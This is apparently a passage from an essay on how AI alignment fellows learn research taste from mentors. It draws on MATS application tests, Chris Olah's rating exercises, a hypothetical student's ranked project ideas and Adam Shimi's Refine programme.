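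Fellows also get very different amounts of practice at choosing problems. *Picking mentors for research programmes*, written by a 2023 MATS participant, reports that some mentors mainly want research engineers to run experiments for them. In the summer 2026 groups, one mentor planned to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week, while a group building cybersecurity tests assigned the direction and left only the tactics to the fellow. Working on assigned problems doesn't rule out learning taste, since Krebs also spent most of his time with Warburg on problems that Warburg had set. But a fellow in that position has to learn it by watching, in much less time than Krebs had.

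*Applying to MATS* describes fellows spending the early weeks learning how their mentor likes to work and what "good progress" looks like in open-ended research. This is close to what the laureates called a standard of work. The programme lasts 12 weeks, so a fellow who needs a month to learn that standard has two months left to use it.

### What mentors look for

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has mentored about 60 MATS fellows. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* asks applicants to investigate a hypothesis and write up the evidence for and against it, and says his ideal application teaches him something new. He values clear writing, technical skill, scepticism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions.

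In 2025 Nanda described taste as something researchers use throughout a project. It helps them decide whether a strange result deserves another week, which experiment would separate two explanations, and what to leave out of the paper. He thinks talent plays a part but that people mostly learn taste, and he compares this to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and improves as it sees more examples. Some of these examples arrive slowly. A researcher finds out within hours whether code works, but may wait months to find out whether a project was a good idea. So Nanda expects judgment about projects to develop later than judgment about experiments, and he warns that people tend to become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are any good.

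MATS tries to measure applicants' research taste before they arrive. In one test for the summer 2026 cohort, applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with mentors' choices. In a random pairing of an applicant ranked by at least one mentor with an applicant ranked by none, the ranked applicant has the higher score about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of applicants in the test's top band and 12 per cent of those in the bottom band.

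So the test captures a little of what mentors want. MATS's general score for research, technical and personal skills did about as well (62 per cent), and the two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should work better than using either alone. But the outcome was mentors' opinions of applicants, not the quality of the applicants' later research. Mentors may also have seen the test results when they chose, which would make the test look more predictive than it is.

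Mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme are a little closer to an outcome measure. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Across three earlier cohorts, information in applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in these ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Coding could still matter, because most weak programmers had already been turned away, much as most economists had dropped out before they reached Tol's list of Nobel candidates.

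The four ratings also tend to rise and fall together, and a single factor accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. Mentors seem to form one overall impression of a fellow that influences all four ratings, so an improvement in taste would be hard to detect from them.

### Ranking projects with a mentor

In *Research Taste Exercises* (colah, 2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested several ways to get feedback faster. In the simplest, a researcher lists ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they still disagree about after some reflection. Rating twenty ideas might take an hour, while testing them all at three months each would take five years.

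A hypothetical student, Maya, tries this with five ideas.

| Project idea | Maya's rating | Mentor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Train a detector for lies, using trivia questions | 9 | 4 |
| Collect a larger set of harmful requests for testing models | 7 | 3 |
| Check whether a monitor still works when the model knows about it | 6 | 7 |
| Prove a theorem about when a system would accept being switched off | 4 | 5 |
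| Repeat a well-known result on a newer model | 3 | 8 |

The two orders are nearly opposite. They score −0.8 on the usual scale for comparing rankings, where 1 means identical and −1 means exactly reversed. The conversation about the score is more useful than the score itself, because Maya and her mentor turn out to disagree for different reasons.

The mentor asks Maya how she would know that the lie detector was detecting lies. A model that is mistaken about the capital of Australia also says something false, so the detector might be responding to any false statement. Maya suggests adding questions that the model gets wrong by honest mistake and checking that the detector doesn't flag those answers. He raises his rating to 7, and she has learned to ask the same question about any detector.

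Their disagreement about repeating the well-known result comes mostly from a difference in information, not taste. He knows that two other groups are building on the result and that repeating it would take a week. Once Maya learns this, she rates the idea an 8.

The collection of harmful requests is a harder case, because he can say only that he finds such collections dull. He may have good reasons that he can't put into words, or he may just dislike that kind of work. If Maya rates the next such idea lower, she will agree with him more often either way, and she won't know whether she has learned good judgment or only his dislike.

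Nanda recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it, then finding out why the prediction was wrong. Maya could also write down two ratings for each idea, her own and her guess at her mentor's, so that she learns to predict him without having to adopt his opinions. Olah suggests watching what happens when other people try an idea that one has already had, and Maya can use the results to check both her judgment and her mentor's. If another group builds the collection and it exposes a serious weakness in several models, she has some evidence that she was right.

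Olah called his suggestions rough notes and claimed only that trying some of them had helped him and occasionally the people he mentored. He expected the ratings to be a poor substitute for results, but hoped that having many more ratings than results would make up for it.

### The mentor's judgment and the mentor's agenda

A larger number of ratings does make up for random mistakes. It can't make up for a bias that the mentor applies every time. Suppose that

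rating = quality + 2 points if the idea belongs to the mentor's own agenda + random error,

and that the random error is typically about 2 points. Averaged over 100 ideas from his agenda, the error shrinks to about 0.2 points, but the 2-point bonus is still there. A diligent student will learn the bonus as thoroughly as she learns anything about quality. A second mentor with a different agenda would help to expose it, which is one more reason to want two dissimilar advisers.

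Newcomers without a mentor are not obviously better off. Adam Shimi, who worked on training alignment researchers at the London company Conjecture, thought that people starting alone would struggle to get any feedback. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he wrote that the field's main online forum offered them almost nothing, so they had to ask researchers they usually didn't know. They may spend a year on an idea that an experienced researcher could have shown in ten minutes to be hopeless.

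But Shimi also thought mentors passed on "ontological commitments", his term for assumptions about what the alignment problem consists of. An apprentice whose mentor sees deception as the central danger will probably notice problems of deception everywhere. She may become excellent at choosing among them without ever asking whether the central danger is something else. This influence is more than a preference for the mentor's topic, because she can change topics and still keep his assumptions.

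Olah gave a similar warning about whole communities. He advised researchers to ask how their own group's taste had been wrong in recent years, and to work out the strongest version of what a rival school believes. In *Two rules for good research taste*, the machine-learning researcher who writes as agarriga describes learning too late that a group's taste can be wrong. He spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning and understood only at the end why it would never work. He felt that the professors and experienced postdocs must have known and hadn't told him.

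In comments that Olah collected, Christian Szegedy, another machine-learning researcher, said that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors, while most of his best work was on ideas that everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias. People who ignored their mentors and wasted five years are seldom asked for advice about research. The laureates' praise for their masters is subject to the same bias.

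### Standards that few results have tested

Fischer's apprentices could see that his methods worked, because other chemists could repeat his experiments and build on them. Even apprentices who joined a future laureate long before the prize were learning from someone whose taste had already been tested, to some extent, by whether his experiments succeeded or failed.

Zuckerman could also start with scientists who had already won the Nobel Prize. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for alignment, because nobody knows which current approaches will turn out to have mattered. In 2022, Shimi thought none of them looked like a full solution. Choosing which of today's mentors to copy is like choosing a laboratory in Berlin in 1903 without knowing which ones would flourish.

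The size of a lineage doesn't show that its standards are right either. Emmanuel Stupanus, who opposed empirical evidence, has hundreds of laureates among his academic descendants. If a mentor trains 60 people and they all find good jobs, this shows only that employers like the mentor's taste. The 17,000 citations that MATS reports for its publications have the same limitation, because most of them presumably come from people in the same or neighbouring fields. If those people share a mistake, papers that repeat it will be cited more.

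AI alignment has no equivalent of the Nobel Prize, so training programmes rely on experts' opinions to find masters. MATS has asked advisers to rate potential mentors and has used the average ratings to decide how many fellows each mentor should get. It also considered whether additional mentors would make the research more diverse, which offsets the advisers' own preferences a little. This is a sensible way to choose mentors when results are scarce, but in Nobel science, experts' opinions were checked against more experiments.

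The contrast is weaker for standards of work than for research taste. Alignment researchers can check whether a lie detector still works on new questions, or whether a result holds on another model. A mentor who makes a fellow run those checks is teaching a practice that has been tested many times, in alignment and elsewhere. Michael Brown's mentor did the same. Such a mentor could be excellent at judging whether a finding is true and still be no better than anyone else at predicting whether it will matter for the AI systems of 2035.

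Mentors in any field can also pass on bad methods. In alignment, bad judgment about which problems to work on may take longer to show, since the final test of an approach may come only with more capable systems. The consequences may be worse than the years a Nobel master wasted on the wrong problem, because an alignment researcher who is wrong about the central danger may find out only when it is too late to work on the right one.

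### Refine

Shimi tried to give newcomers feedback without giving them a mentor's agenda. At Conjecture he set up Refine, a three-month programme for conceptual researchers, who work mainly on how to understand the alignment problem. It ran from August to October 2022 and aimed to produce more people with radically different research agendas of their own. Shimi contrasted this with MATS, which he called an accelerated PhD because it trained people for agendas that already existed.

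Shimi selected five participants for resourcefulness and access to unusual ideas. They spent the first two weeks reading and debating the history and philosophy of science and how people think about alignment. For the next ten weeks they repeated a cycle in which a participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, interesting parts and limits. If the idea had promise, the participant pursued the questions that came out of the discussion. If not, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Shimi mentored them as a generalist, in place of specialists, and was supposed to see the merits and faults of almost any approach.

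The programme failed by his own target, scoring 0 out of 5 according to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it wasn't radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

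Shimi blamed his recruiting first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities with a strong interest in AI risk, and the applicants were similar in many ways. That approach was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected applicants more strictly for independence and the ability to learn from mistakes, and started with a broad tour of existing work and exercises in finding its flaws.

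The mentor's own agenda may also have influenced participants. Shimi recalled that the sessions were mostly feedback on ideas and discussion of two concepts from his own work, "Unbounded Atomic Optimization" and "Epistemological Vigilance". Even a generalist with no research topic to pass on has views about how to think. Before they started, participants had also read posts by established researchers such as John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, who had both agreed to help evaluate the results. Anyone whose idea rejected these researchers' assumptions would have been judged partly by them.

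Still, five people are too few to show that the method can't work. If one in 20 people like these would develop a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none 77 per cent of the time. Even if one in five would, the figure is 33 per cent. Shimi also judged the programme only a few weeks after it ended, which is very early for this kind of work. The participants had published about 25 posts, and all five said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just spent three months on a programme rarely say it wasn't useful.

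Shimi planned no further cohorts. He had come to doubt the goal of training new people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought he could do more by working on that question directly.

The AFFINE alignment seminar was an intensive retreat in which participants mostly taught each other and looked for new ways to frame the problem, though they could also talk to mentors. Peers have less authority than a mentor, so they are easier to disagree with. But if participants all learned about alignment from the same websites, they may arrive with the same assumptions.

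### Following alignment apprentices

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyses data on more than 600 participants in AI safety fellowships. It leaves several questions for further work, including how many alumni still work in the field after one, two or three years, which fellowships lead to which laboratories, and how many alumni would have entered the field without a fellowship. The writer called the last question the "Golden Egg" and did not yet know how to answer it.

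The MATS waiting list might be a place to start measuring the programme's effect. About 63 applicants were waitlisted for summer 2026, and they were presumably much more like the 120 or so who got offers than the other 2,000 applicants were. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 75 per cent of the fellows and 60 per cent of the waitlisted are working in the field three years later. The programme would then have raised the share by at most about 15 percentage points, since the people with offers were probably a little stronger to begin with. Some of the waitlisted will get in on a later attempt, and the comparison would have to account for them.

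That would still be a study of careers. Zuckerman asked about lineages, and an equivalent study for alignment would need to record who trained whom and how each apprentice's judgment changed. Having students rank projects before and after their training would work here too, if the fellows' mentors and some outside experts also ranked the projects. If fellows' rankings moved closer to their own mentor's but not to the outsiders', they would have learned the mentor's agenda. If their rankings moved closer to both, they might have learned something more general, or just the prevailing opinion. Only the projects' eventual results could distinguish between those two, and people might never agree on what some of the results were.

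### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do some research themselves, but their judgment seems to lag behind their technical skill. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished work, but the original authors rejected both results. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* offers a partial explanation. It argues that an AI system improves when it has a good internal sense of what is working and can explore faster than its errors build up, and that this is why models have advanced steadily at proving theorems and writing code but less at writing prose and at long-term research taste. Two case studies are too few to show how large the gap is, and it may not last. It may also be hard to measure with tests like the one at MATS, where 24 applicants flagged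 for misusing AI tools averaged 64 points, the same as the best group of honest applicants. Training AI systems on researchers' ratings of ideas, as Maya trained herself on her mentor's, might improve their judgment, but in alignment it would also teach them whatever agenda those researchers share.
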